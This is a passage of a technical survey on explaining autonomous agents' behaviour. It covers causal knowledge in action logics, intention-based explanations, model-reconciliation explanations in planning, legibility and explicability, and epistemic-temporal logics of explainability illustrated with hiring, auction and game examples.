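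The agent can find out by testing the block. If it knows that the fragile blocks at the start were exactly the glass ones, it can learn all the causes by sensing whether block 1 is glass. Khan and Lespérance prove that, in general, sensing whether a fact holds reveals every cause of an effect if all the possibilities that agree with the sensor reading have the same causes as the actual situation. They also prove that an agent which knows whether an action was a cause keeps this knowledge for as long as it knows that the effect holds. When the complete history is given, ordinary first-order reasoning is enough to compute the causes.

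Their other example shows how knowledge can be part of the explanation. A thief goes to a bank, queues, peeks at a customer's PIN, leaves the queue, steals the card, drinks a complimentary coffee and withdraws $500. The causes of the thief having $500 are going to the bank, peeking, stealing and withdrawing. Peeking changes only what the thief knows, but it is a cause because the withdrawal requires knowing the PIN.

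These results assume that agents observe every action and that actions have predictable outcomes. *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) drops the second assumption, so an agent may also be unsure what its own actions did.

### From an action to the motive behind it

*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) adds motives to this logic. Each agent has a list of goals in order of priority. The procedure for finding its intentions starts with all the futures that are possible given what the agent knows, then goes down the list. If at least one remaining future achieves a goal, the procedure keeps that goal and discards the futures that don't achieve it. Otherwise, it skips the goal. The agent intends whatever is true in all the remaining futures.

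Rostamigiv and Khan (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, use this to define explanations. An action explains an observed effect if either of the following holds:

1. It is a cause of the effect.
2. It caused the intention behind another action that explains the effect.

In their example, a drone's highest priority is to reach its destination. It would also like to visit a waypoint, but doesn't know there is a thunderstorm there. After take-off, a controller tells the drone about the storm and asks it to visit a different waypoint. The controller's message depends on its beliefs about the drone, because in this logic an agent can inform another of a fact only if it does not know that the other already knows that fact. The drone now knows it can't reach the stormy waypoint, so it gives up that goal and takes the new route.

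The drone's flight to the new waypoint directly caused its visit, and its take-off was an indirect cause, since it had to be in the air to fly there. These causes don't do much to explain why the drone visited the waypoint. It flew there because it intended to, and Rostamigiv and Khan show that the controller's request was the only cause of this intention. The request therefore also explains the visit, although it is not a cause of the visit under the definition of cause they use.

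Most people would also want to hear about the storm. It can't be an explanation under this definition, because explanations have to be actions from the recorded history and the storm was there from the start. The warning is an action, but it did not cause the intention, because drones in this model adopt every requested goal, whatever they know about the weather. The account traces the behaviour to the person who gave the order without giving a good reason for the order. This may suit someone assigning responsibility, and Khan and colleagues note that later work in this line defines causal responsibility.

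### Are the reasons real?

A critic can object that an explanation citing an agent's beliefs and goals is trivial if the program really selects its actions by checking them, because it only repeats the program, and is a made-up rationalisation if the program works some other way.

If the agent in the coffee example runs the same tree that generates its explanations, the beliefs and desires they cite are guaranteed to match its decision. The agent did check whether Ann was in, and it would have had another option if she had been. An investigator wants that guarantee, but the explanation can still be wrong about the world. If a faulty sensor indicated that Ann was out when she was in, "Ann was not in her office" correctly explains the agent's choice but is false, and the investigator still has to find the fault.

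The objection is much stronger against valuings, because Winikoff's rule derives them from the choice itself. If the agent picks at random between kitchen and shop coffee, the explanation will cite a preference for whichever it picked. In the 2022 version, the agent cares most about quality and ranks shop coffee above kitchen coffee. If a bug sent that agent to the kitchen when it had money, an explanation under the 2026 rule would cite a preference for kitchen coffee and hide the bug.

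This can be fixed by recording the quality, price and distance of each option, as the 2022 goal tree does. Winikoff notes that the 2026 version could include such information too. An engineer could then compare the claimed preference with the recorded values and notice the conflict. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) goes further by making values part of how the agent selects its plans, so that a valuing given in an explanation can be something that influenced the choice. Winikoff has a separate rule for agents that take the first available option on a list. Under this rule, the explanation cites only the failed conditions of earlier options, not a preference.

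Other methods add the reasons from outside. Rostamigiv and Khan's definition relies on a "black-box" program that recognises the intention behind each action. If this program identifies the wrong intention, the analysis will correctly find the cause of an intention that played no part in the action. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) uses statistical models of behaviour, called policy graphs, to explain what agents do and for what purpose. *AgentSpeaX* criticises some explanation methods for BDI agents on similar grounds, because they use extra machinery that runs alongside the agent instead of working directly from how it executes its program. These methods include the one in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022), in which a user and an agent gradually compare their records of what happened.

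Reasons that come from outside the agent can still be tested. If an agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee, it should choose the kitchen whenever both are available and nothing else differs. An agent that chooses at random will fail this test after a few runs. Passing shows that the stated preference predicts the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent computes anything like a preference. The same distinction matters when a language model generates reasons for its behaviour.

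User studies can't close this gap, because the participants who ranked the coffee explanations had no way to check whether the stated preferences were real. Valuings are the factor people like most in these explanations and also the one most likely to be invented. A designer who includes them should make the agent log its ranking of the options before it chooses, so an investigator can compare that ranking with what the agent did.

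## Can an explanation be a correction of the listener's model?

A truthful account of an agent's reasons can still leave a listener puzzled if the listener is wrong about the effects or costs of the agent's actions. Suppose a hospital robot takes the lift to bring medicine to a ward. A nurse expected it to use the corridor, which she believes is the fastest way. But cleaners have closed part of the corridor, and the detour makes that route the slowest. Once she knows this, she can see for herself why the robot took the lift.

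Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) base a definition of explanation on such corrections in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They work on automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. They criticise earlier work for explaining plans only in terms of the planner's own model, which helps few people other than engineers who already know that model. Their definition, like Halpern and Pearl's, makes an explanation relative to a listener, but it allows the listener to be mistaken as well as uninformed.

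### Making the plan optimal in her model

A planning model specifies the initial state, the goal and the available actions, each with preconditions, effects and a cost. A plan is *optimal* if it reaches the goal and no other plan that reaches it has a lower total cost. The robot plans with one model, $M^R$, but the listener thinks it uses another, $M^H$. The robot's plan π is optimal in $M^R$ but may look wasteful or even impossible in $M^H$.

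An explanation is a set of changes that turn $M^H$ into a new model $\hat{M}$, in which π is closer to optimal than before. Each change must bring the listener's model into line with the robot's. The explanation is *complete* if π becomes optimal, where $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of π in model M:

$$C(\pi, \hat{M}) = \min_{\pi'} C(\pi', \hat{M})$$

In the hospital, the robot and the nurse disagree about all three routes:

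| Route | Minutes in the robot's model | Minutes in the nurse's model |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 4 | 6 |
| Corridor | 8 | 3 |
| Courtyard | 5 | 9 |

"The corridor takes 8 minutes" is a complete explanation because it makes the lift, at 6 minutes, the fastest route in her model. No other single correction does this. A complete explanation that makes the fewest possible changes is *minimally complete*.

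The nurse still has two false beliefs. If a colleague later tells her that the courtyard takes only 5 minutes, it will seem faster than the lift, and the robot's choice will puzzle her again even though everything she has learned is true. To prevent this, a *monotonic* explanation must keep the plan optimal whichever of the remaining differences she learns about later. The smallest monotonic explanation here is "the corridor takes 8 minutes and the lift takes 4". She can keep believing that the courtyard takes 9 minutes, because the true figure would not make it faster than the lift.

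Corrections can also concern what actions do. The 2017 paper uses the example of Fetch, a real robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also makes the robot crouch. Suppose a user knows none of this and wonders why the robot tucked in its arm. The explanation "Moving requires a tucked arm" is minimally complete. But if she then learns that moving also requires crouching, she will think the plan fails, because she doesn't know that tucking makes the robot crouch.

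Chakraborti and colleagues give a monotonic explanation with two corrections: moving requires crouching, and tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch. Nothing disclosed later can make this plan look wrong, but the user may conclude that crouching alone is enough and next time send the robot off with its arm out. The explanation "moving requires a tucked arm, and tucking makes the robot crouch" is just as short, is also monotonic, and avoids this mistake. The definition doesn't rank this explanation higher, because it covers only the plan under discussion.

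### What does the search cost?

To find a minimally complete explanation, the algorithm starts from the listener's model and tries single corrections, then pairs and so on, until the plan is optimal in the corrected model. Each attempt can require solving a new planning problem to find the cost of the best plan in that model.

To find the smallest monotonic explanation, the algorithm starts from the robot's model and puts the listener's mistakes back in. Putting back the nurse's belief about the courtyard leaves the lift optimal. Putting back either of her other two beliefs does not, so the algorithm can discard every combination that includes one of them. It tests only four of the eight possible models. The explanation corrects the two beliefs that the algorithm could not put back.

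Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems and created the listener's model by deleting random parts of the robot's model. In block-stacking problems with ten differences, complete explanations needed only two or three corrections and monotonic ones three to five. In delivery problems with five differences, both kinds needed four or five, so they had to cover all or nearly all of the differences.

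The search slows down sharply as the number of differences between the models grows. On four block-stacking problems, finding a minimally complete explanation took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, but between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the optimality test with simple checks, such as whether every action in the plan contributes something. In two of twelve problems, this version returned three corrections but a complete explanation needs five, so the plan was still not optimal in the listener's model.

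### Knowledge bases and uncertain listeners

Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, use a more general version from their earlier work, in which the two models are *knowledge bases*, or sets of logical formulas. The explanandum φ can be any formula that follows from the agent's knowledge base but not from the listener's, such as a statement that a plan is optimal or that a schedule cannot meet certain requests. An explanation consists of formulas $\epsilon^+$ from the agent's knowledge base that the listener should add, and formulas $\epsilon^-$ from her own that she should give up:

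$$(KB_h \cup \epsilon^+) \setminus \epsilon^- \models \varphi$$

The listener's corrected beliefs must be consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the nurse knows that the robot takes the lift whenever the corridor is closed, but believes that the corridor is open. She has to add "the corridor is closed" and give up "the corridor is open". Dominik and Drechsler's condition requires the explanandum to follow from the listener's beliefs plus the explanation, so it covers adding beliefs but not giving them up.

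The search is still hard in this general framework. With a limit of 500 seconds, the algorithm solved 25 of 37 planning problems when the listener's knowledge base was a lightly damaged copy of the agent's, and 22 of 37 when the damage was heaviest.

An agent rarely knows exactly what a listener believes. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore also put weights on the formulas in her knowledge base, which determine a probability $P_h$ for every formula. An explanation must make the explanandum more probable, and giving up $\epsilon^-$ must make $\epsilon^+$ more probable:

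$$P_h(\varphi \mid \epsilon^+) > P_h(\varphi) \qquad P_h(\epsilon^+ \mid \neg\epsilon^-) > P_h(\epsilon^+)$$

One of their abstract examples can be applied to the hospital. The nurse is fairly sure that it is a weekday and that the corridor never closes on weekdays, and she thinks the robot is as likely to take the lift as not. The robot tells her that the corridor is closed and that it takes the lift when this happens. If she accepts this, her probability that the robot takes the lift rises from 0.5 to 1. But given her other beliefs, the robot's statement has a probability of only 0.09, so she may well think the robot is wrong. If the robot also tells her that her rule about weekdays is false, the probability of its statement rises to 0.5.

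An explanation can meet the first condition even if it raises the probability only slightly. For example, "The robot takes the lift when the corridor is closed" is enough by itself to meet it, by raising the probability that the robot takes the lift from 0.5 to 0.55. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore rank explanations, partly by how much they raise the two probabilities.

Another approach is to look for corrections that work for every model the listener might have, which *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes as "conformant" explanations. If the robot doesn't know whether the nurse has the right figure for the courtyard, it has to correct both the corridor and the lift, which gives the monotonic explanation. With k such unknowns, the corrections have to work for $2^k$ possible models.

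### Do people give and use such corrections?

In a 2018 follow-up, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues ran two studies about a search-and-rescue robot. The robot knows where rubble blocks the way in a damaged building, but its commander outside has an old map.

In the first study, 22 people took the robot's role and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. The 12 people with no limit on information mostly marked every difference between the maps, and many added written comments. The other ten had to use as little information as possible and mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People in both groups were more convinced that such corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

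In the second study, 27 people took the commander's role and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. People who asked for explanations mostly judged the routes correctly.

This is good evidence that people can use corrections once they have them. We learn little from it about whether a robot can find the right ones, because the researchers gave participants their maps and so knew exactly what each "commander" believed. A changed map is also much easier to take in than a changed precondition. The number of corrections isn't all that matters. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites a finding that people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

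### Behaviour that needs no message

An agent can also try to avoid puzzling people in the first place. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, distinguish three properties that earlier work often mixed up:

| Property | What the behaviour does | The agent chooses behaviour to |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability | matches what the observer expects | minimise $\delta(\tau, \tau^E)$ |
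| Legibility | reveals the agent's goal | maximise $P(g \mid \hat\tau)$ |
| Predictability | reveals what the agent will do next | maximise $P(\tau' \mid \hat\tau, M^H)$ |

Here τ is the agent's whole run, $\tau^E$ is the closest run that the observer expects, and δ is a distance measure, such as the difference in cost. The observer has seen the first part of the run, $\hat\tau$, and τ′ is the rest. The agent's real goal is g.

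If two equally short corridors lead to the ward, either choice is explicable, but the nurse can't predict which one the robot will take. If the robot first drives in a circle and then enters a corridor with only one exit, its behaviour is predictable from then on but hardly explicable. Legibility matters when the nurse doesn't know whether the robot is going to the ward or the kitchen; she could infer that it is going to the ward if it turned that way early.

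These definitions make different assumptions about the observer. Legibility assumes that she considers several goals, including the real one, while the other two assume that she has a single model of the agent. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, combine them by letting her consider many models. One of these, $M^0$, stands for "I have no idea what it is doing" and gives all behaviours the same probability. Explicability is then proportional to the total probability of the other models after she has watched the agent:

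$$\mathcal{E}(\hat\tau) \propto \sum_{M \neq M^0} P(M \mid \hat\tau)$$

Suppose the nurse initially assigns probability 0.9 to her model of the robot and 0.1 to $M^0$. In her model, each extra minute makes a route less likely by a factor of e (about 2.7), while $M^0$ makes all three routes equally likely. When the robot takes the lift, the probability of her model drops to 0.56. If she had known that the corridor takes 8 minutes, it would have risen to 0.96. Correcting the listener's model can therefore make the same behaviour more explicable.

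Legibility counts only the models with the right goal, and $M^0$ is never one of them, so behaviour that baffles the observer cannot be legible either. Older methods did not account for this and could produce strange detours. For example, an office robot might swerve as far from the mail as possible to show that it was fetching coffee. Sreedharan and colleagues showed 30 people such a path on a map that also contained a plant and a bin, and told them that the robot might have other tasks. Twenty-seven said that it was after neither coffee nor mail. Of the 31 people who saw a more direct path, 28 correctly chose coffee. This is strong evidence against exaggerated signals in cluttered places. But some participants may have mistakenly thought that the robot was heading for the plant or the bin, rather than being baffled by its path.

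### When should the agent change its plan instead?

A plan that matches the listener's expectations saves the robot a message but may cost it more to carry out. The 2018 search-and-rescue study reports these averages:

| The robot follows | Cost of the plan | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| its own optimal plan | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| a compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| the plan the listener expects | 16 | 0 |

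Going from the optimal plan to the compromise adds 3 units of plan cost and saves 1.5 corrections, or 2 units per correction. Avoiding the last correction adds another 7.5 units. On these figures, the robot should keep its own plan and explain it fully if avoiding a correction is worth less than 2 units, and do what the listener expects only if it is worth more than 7.5. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of cases. Doing what the listener expects also saves fewer messages than the table suggests, because participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was optimal on their own map.

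The robot can't always do what people expect. It can't drive through rubble, for example, even if the commander expects it to. And if it always does what people expect, it leaves their false beliefs in place, which Sreedharan and colleagues compare to a white lie. They suggest a milder version, in which the robot picks the plan closest to the listener's expectations from those that are optimal in its own model. Choosing a suboptimal plan to match expectations makes sense if there is no time or no channel for a message and the false belief is harmless, but a commander who may send people down the same corridor needs the correction.

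### What if the correction is wrong?

The 2017 definition assumes that the listener's model is known and in the same format as the robot's, and that she can plan as well as the robot can. Neither assumption is realistic for most people. In the worst case, as Vasileiou and colleagues note, the agent can start from an empty listener model, but it then has to tell her many things she already knows.

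Several papers try to avoid needing the user's model in advance. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) notes that spelling out everything they believe would be cumbersome for users, so it has a language model predict the differences between the user's model and the robot's. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) approximates the user's model from the arguments she makes in a dialogue. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the user asks a question such as "why not the corridor?", and the planner adds it to the planning problem as a constraint. The planner can then compare the resulting plan with the original without guessing what the user believes.

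If the robot guesses wrong about what the listener knows, it can usually tell from her response. Suppose it assumes that the nurse knows about the corridor and tells her only that the lift takes 4 minutes. She still believes that the corridor takes 3 minutes, so she will ask again.

A false correction is harder to notice, because "the corridor takes 12 minutes" would satisfy her just as well as the true figure of 8. Chakraborti and colleagues rule this out by requiring every change to agree with the robot's model, and they warn that a planner without this requirement could deceive people. But the robot's model may itself be wrong. If a faulty sensor has introduced an error, as in the coffee example, the robot will "correct" a nurse who was right, and its explanation will still count as complete. The logical version has the same problem, since it assumes the agent's knowledge base is true.

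*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) allows corrections in both directions, so the user can also correct the agent's model or suggest actions for its plan. This would help a nurse who has just walked down the corridor, but not a commander whose only information comes from the robot. Participants in the search-and-rescue game were in the commander's position and had no way to check the robot's corrections, yet most of them strongly agreed that their trust in it had grown.

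## When does an observer know why something happened?

A robot that corrects a nurse's model has to guess what she believes. Another definition of explainability avoids this guess and uses only a model of the system and a list of what each agent can observe. Under this definition, an agent knows why something happened if the same explanation is true on every run that fits the agent's observations. In October 2025, Finkbeiner and Siber published YLTL ("whY Linear-time Temporal Logic"), a logic for explainability requirements. It lets engineers nest temporal, knowledge and counterfactual operators inside one another. Finkbeiner and colleagues presented an extension, YLTL², at a conference the following month.

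### One hiring system, two views of it

The example in Finkbeiner and Siber is a simplified hiring system that runs in rounds. In each round, an applicant, who is either male or female, applies for a job in accounting, sales or IT. At the same moment, a recruiter chooses a preferred job and a preferred gender. The applicant gets an offer if both match. The rounds go on forever, so the agent called "Applicant" represents a stream of different people.

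In the visible version of the system, the applicant sees the recruiter's preference after she has applied. In the hidden version, she sees only her own application and whether she got an offer. The versions differ only in what she can learn. Seeing the preference afterwards doesn't give her any more control, because she can't ensure that she ever gets an offer in either version.

Finkbeiner and Siber's main requirement is *internal counterfactual explainability*:

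$$\Box\Big(\neg\textit{offer} \to \bigvee_{\alpha,\beta \in Att(a)} K_a\big((\alpha \wedge \beta) \;\Diamond\!\!\to_a\; \textit{offer}\big)\Big)$$

From left to right, the symbols mean:

- $\Box$: at every step,
- $\neg\textit{offer} \to$: if there is no offer,
- $\bigvee_{\alpha,\beta \in Att(a)}$: then for at least one pair of applicant attributes, such as "sales" and "female",
- $K_a$: the applicant knows that
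- $(\alpha \wedge \beta) \;\Diamond\!\!\to_a\; \textit{offer}$: if she had applied with that pair, she might have got an offer.

The requirement is "internal" because the pair contains only the applicant's own attributes. Using "might" instead of "would" matters when the pair is impossible. "If she had been both male and female, she would have got an offer" is true only because no run satisfies the "if" part. She would know this on every run, so every system would meet the requirement. The "might" version is false. When the pair is possible, the two versions agree here because each combination of job and gender has exactly one closest alternative.

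Taken literally, the formula also covers the initial state, where nobody has applied yet and an offer is impossible on every run, so even the visible version fails there. Applying the requirement only to rounds with an application fixes this, just as the requirement on the toy hiring program applied only to rejections.

Suppose a woman applies for IT, and the recruiter wants a woman for sales. In the visible version, the recruiter has the same preference on every run that looks like this one to the applicant. She therefore knows that applying for sales would have got her an offer, and the requirement holds.

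In the hidden version, applying for sales would still have worked, but she doesn't know it. Everything would have looked the same to her if the recruiter had wanted a woman for accounting, and then a sales application would have failed too. From her rejection, she can infer only that the recruiter did not want a woman for IT. This leaves five possible preferences, and each of the other five applications would have succeeded under only one of them. A vaguer answer such as "any job except IT" doesn't work either, because the recruiter may have wanted a man for IT. No answer is true on all the runs she considers possible, so she doesn't know why she was rejected.

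### Knowing that there is an answer

The rejected applicant in the hidden version does know that *some* other application would have worked. Finkbeiner and Siber call this *weak counterfactual explainability*. In symbols, the knowledge operator moves in front of the "or":

$$\Box\Big(\neg\textit{offer} \to K_a \bigvee_{\alpha,\beta \in Att(a)} \big((\alpha \wedge \beta) \;\Diamond\!\!\to_a\; \textit{offer}\big)\Big)$$

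Internal explainability implies weak explainability, because anyone who knows that a particular pair would have worked also knows that some pair would have. The converse is false, because the hidden version satisfies the weak requirement but not the internal one.

The formula above follows Finkbeiner and Siber's description of the requirement, but their printed formula puts the "or" inside the "if" part: "if she had applied with some pair or other, she might have got an offer". She did apply with some pair, so the closest alternative is what actually happened, and she got no offer. The printed formula is therefore false at every rejection in both versions.

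The difference between knowing that there is an answer and knowing the answer is familiar from philosophy. Xu, Wang and Studer (2016), in *A Logic of Knowing Why*, illustrate it with the question "Who murdered Mary?" Someone who asks this already knows that somebody murdered her, and wants there to be somebody of whom she knows that they did it. Xu and colleagues treat "why" in the same way, where $E(x, \varphi)$ means that x explains φ:

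$$\text{before asking: } K\,\exists x\,E(x,\varphi) \qquad\quad \text{after a good answer: } \exists x\,K\,E(x,\varphi)$$

Weak explainability therefore guarantees only that the applicant has good reason to ask what she should have done differently.

### Answers the applicant cannot act on

Suppose applicants can't obtain the qualifications for accounting, but the recruiter sometimes wants an accountant. In those cases, no application would have succeeded, so the system fails the internal requirement even if the applicant sees the preference, and it also fails the weak requirement.

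*General counterfactual explainability* allows α and β to be the recruiter's attributes as well, so "If the recruiter had wanted a woman for IT, I might have got an offer" counts as an answer. Internal explainability implies general explainability because every internal answer is also allowed under the general definition. The system without accounting qualifications shows that the reverse is false.

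The general requirement is too easy to meet, though. Even in the hidden version, a woman who applied for IT knows that she would have got an offer if the recruiter had wanted a woman for IT. This is true whatever the recruiter actually wanted, so she learns nothing from it, yet it is enough for the hidden version to meet the requirement.

We can prevent this by banning answers with superfluous parts. Finkbeiner and Siber show how to express this ban in their discussion of actual causes. If the recruiter wanted a woman for sales, a change of job alone would have been enough, so "a woman" is superfluous. If the recruiter wanted a man for sales, both parts are needed. The applicant can't tell these cases apart, so the hidden version correctly fails again. The list of answers must then also include single attributes, because sometimes only one attribute was wrong.

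Some answers are about the applicant but give her nothing to act on, such as "If I had been a man." The subscript on $\Diamond\!\!\to_a$ marks whose measure of closeness applies, and Finkbeiner and Siber use the applicant's measure to exclude from her alternatives every run in which her gender is different. With those runs excluded, even the visible version fails the internal requirement if a woman applies for IT and the recruiter wanted a man for IT.

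The recruiter's measure can still include changes to the applicant's gender, so the recruiter knows that a man with the same application would have got an offer. Finkbeiner and Siber call this *external counterfactual explainability*, meaning that another agent knows which of the applicant's attributes would have led to an offer. Both agents see the same facts, so what they know differs only because they consider different alternatives.

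Excluding gender makes sense if the explanation is meant to tell the applicant what to do next time. It is a bad idea if she suspects discrimination, because she then wants to know whether a man would have got the job. A designer who wants to serve both purposes needs two requirements, one with each measure.

The measure can also leave some alternatives incomparable, which Lewis's original account did not allow. Suppose an applicant has neither a certificate nor a reference. One minimal change gives her the certificate, and another gives her the reference. On Lewis's wording, "if she had had a certificate or a reference, she would have had a certificate" is true, because it is enough that she has a certificate in one of these alternatives. YLTL therefore adds a stricter "would", which makes the sentence false because she has no certificate in the other alternative.

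### From single counterfactuals to whole causes

A list of possible answers works for the hiring system because an application has only two attributes. In an auction that can stay open for any length of time, every extra step adds another chance to bid, so no finite list covers all the explanations a bidder might need. Finkbeiner and colleagues solved this in YLTL² by replacing the list with a variable X that stands for a whole temporal cause. Their basic requirement is *internal causal explainability*:

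$$\Box\Big(\psi \to \exists X.\; K_a\big(X \overset{Act(a)}{\leadsto} \psi\big)\Big)$$

In words, whenever ψ happens, there is a property X such that agent a knows that X is the cause of ψ. The label $Act(a)$ means that we vary only a's actions when working out the cause and keep everyone else's fixed. Because "there is a property X" comes before "agent a knows", the same X must be the cause on every run that a can't distinguish from the actual one.

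An observer can know every action that anyone took and still not know the cause, as with the robot that didn't know whether its block was fragile. A bidder usually knows less, because she can't see everyone's actions.

In another run of the Dutch auction, Bidder 2 bids at the second step, Bidders 1 and 3 bid at the third, and Bidder 2 wins. When the auction closes, Bidder 1 should know why she lost. If several bidders make the first bid at the same step, the model does not specify which of them wins.

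In the blind auction, Bidder 1 sees only whether the auction is open, her own bids and whether she has won. She can't tell when the first rival bid arrived, and the cause of her loss depends on it:

| First rival bid | Cause of her loss, in terms of her own bids |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | she did not bid at step 1 |
| Step 2 (actual) | she bid at neither step 1 nor step 2 |
| Step 3 | none, because she tied for first and lost the draw |

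She doesn't know which row she is in, so the blind auction fails. A public auction, which shows her everyone's bids, passes. Finkbeiner and colleagues also describe a variant of the blind auction that passes while disclosing far less. All bidders get a signal when the first bid arrives. The signal lets her identify the correct row without revealing who made the bid.

Treating explainability as information flow means that the agent must be able to distinguish runs with different causes, but need not distinguish runs with the same cause. A designer can therefore start from a table like this one and add only the observations needed to distinguish rows with different causes. Limiting disclosure matters because privacy requirements call for some runs to look the same.

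### Internal, external and full causal explainability

Bidder 1 might also want to know what the others did to make her lose. *External causal explainability* has the same formula, except that everyone else's actions vary and hers stay fixed. In *full causal explainability*, everyone's actions vary.

Finkbeiner and colleagues give an example in which Bidder 2 bids at the second step, Bidders 2 and 3 bid at the third, and Bidder 1 bids only at the fourth. The external cause of Bidder 1's loss is that Bidder 2 bid at the second step or at least one of Bidders 2 and 3 bid at the third. She would have won only if none of these three bids had been made. From the signal, she learns that someone bid at the second step, but not who it was or what happened afterwards. The auction with the signal is therefore internally but not externally explainable.

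Another test of the requirements uses Rock Paper Scissors, where each player sees her own choice and whether she drew or lost. A player who loses with rock can work out that her opponent chose paper, so she knows everything about the round. A popular variant adds a fourth option, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock in this variant can't tell whether her opponent chose paper or the well, and the choices that would have avoided the loss are different in each case.

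| System | Internal | External | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind auction | no | no | no |
| Public auction | yes | yes | yes |
| Auction with signal | yes | no | no |
| Rock Paper Scissors | yes | yes | yes |
| Rock Paper Scissors with well | no | yes | no |

The auction with the signal and the game with the well together show that neither internal nor external causal explainability implies the other.

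Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that full explainability implies both. The argument for the internal case relies on temporal causes being downward closed. Suppose two runs look the same to Bidder 1 and have the same full cause, C. If changing her bids to s belongs to her internal cause on the first run, then C contains s combined with what the others did on that run. C is also the cause on the second run, so it contains everything closer to the second run than that combination is, including s combined with what the others did on the second run. Her internal cause is therefore the same on both runs, so she knows it.

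The reverse does not hold, even if a system satisfies both the internal and the external requirement. Suppose a vault opens only if Anna and two colleagues all turn their keys. Anna can see from a lamp whether both colleagues turned theirs, and if she turns her own key, she also sees which colleagues turned theirs. Suppose she doesn't turn her key, the lamp stays off and the vault stays shut. She knows the internal and external causes, because she knows that turning her key would not have opened the vault and that nothing her colleagues did could have opened it without her. But she doesn't know the full cause, because she can't tell whether one colleague or neither turned a key, and so doesn't know which combinations of changes would have opened the vault.

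### Why do more agents make one requirement easier and the other harder?

Allowing answers about the recruiter weakens the counterfactual requirement in YLTL, whereas including other bidders' actions strengthens the causal requirement in YLTL². This difference is easy to miss because the papers use such similar names and abbreviate both internal requirements the same way.

In YLTL, the applicant must know one thing that would have helped, and she has more to choose from if she may also mention the recruiter. In YLTL², the bidder must know the exact cause, which covers every combination of changes that would have made a difference. If other people's bids may vary too, there are more combinations to know.

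The word "external" also changes its meaning. In YLTL it refers to who has the knowledge, and in YLTL² to whose actions the explanation is about:

| Requirement | Who must know | What the explanation is about | What they must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal counterfactual | applicant | applicant's attributes | one change that would have helped |
| Weak counterfactual | applicant | applicant's attributes | that some such change exists |
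| General counterfactual | applicant | both agents' attributes | one change that would have helped |
| External counterfactual | recruiter | applicant's attributes | one change that would have helped |
| Internal causal | affected agent | her own actions | the exact cause |
| External causal | affected agent | everyone else's actions | the exact cause |
| Full causal | affected agent | everyone's actions | the exact cause |

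The games that Finkbeiner and colleagues tested show that the internal causal requirement is not simply a stricter form of the internal counterfactual one.

A player who loses with rock in the game with the well doesn't know the exact cause. But she knows that paper would have avoided the loss, since it draws against paper and beats the well. She also knows of such a choice whenever she loses with another option. For her losses, the game therefore meets the counterfactual requirement but not the causal one.

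The opposite happens in a cooperative version of Matching Pennies, in which all players win together if their coins show the same side. Each player sees only her own coin, the result and a signal that turns on when hers is the only coin that doesn't match. Suppose three players lose and her signal stays off. The other two coins must differ from each other, so she knows they would have lost whatever she did, which counts as knowing the exact internal cause. The game meets the causal requirement for any number of players, but it fails the counterfactual one because she could not have changed the result.

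For someone deciding what to do next time, both requirements seem slightly wrong. "Paper would have saved you" and "nothing you did would have changed this" are both good answers. A better requirement would accept either, where each α is a change that the agent could have made:

$$\Box\Big(\psi \to \bigvee_{\alpha} K_a\big(\alpha \;\Diamond\!\!\to_a\; \neg\psi\big) \;\lor\; K_a \bigwedge_{\alpha} \neg\big(\alpha \;\Diamond\!\!\to_a\; \neg\psi\big)\Big)$$

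YLTL can already express this when the list of possible changes is finite. Both games pass, as does the visible hiring system without accounting qualifications, but the original hidden version fails. The exact cause is more useful to an investigator, who may need to know every way an accident could have been avoided.

Finkbeiner and colleagues mention that their approach could also work when X is a kind of explanation other than a temporal cause. If X were one of Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's minimal sufficient reasons, for example, an agent could know one reason that guaranteed the outcome without knowing all of them.

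### How much does "knows" assume?

The knowledge operator assumes perfect memory, which affects the result for the auction with the signal. A bidder who looks at her screen only after the auction has closed may have missed the signal, but the system still counts as explainable because the signal was observable when it appeared. A notice at the end giving the time of the first bid would help this bidder a lot, though it would not change whether the system meets the formal definition.

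Memory causes a problem when one agent in the model represents many people. Suppose the recruiter in the hidden version always keeps the same preference. After five different applications are rejected, only one combination of job and gender is left, so the agent "Applicant" knows what would have worked. But each application may have come from a different person who doesn't know about the others. Modelling each applicant as a separate agent avoids this problem.

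Because the operator also assumes full knowledge of the model and unlimited inference, a system can pass with explanations that nobody can use. If each rejection letter in the hiring system contained a reason code from 1 to 6, one for each preference the recruiter might have, runs with different preferences would look different to the applicant. The system would then pass the internal requirement, even if nobody ever published what the codes mean.

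In the murder example, Xu and colleagues note that "John murdered Mary" may not tell someone who did it if she doesn't know who John is, and that the logician Jaakko Hintikka therefore required her to know this too. An applicant who reads "code 4" is in the same position. Leue and colleagues require that the audience be able to comprehend an explanation's presentation and, separately, to interpret its content. The letter meets the first requirement because the applicant can read the number, but it fails the second because she doesn't know what the number means.

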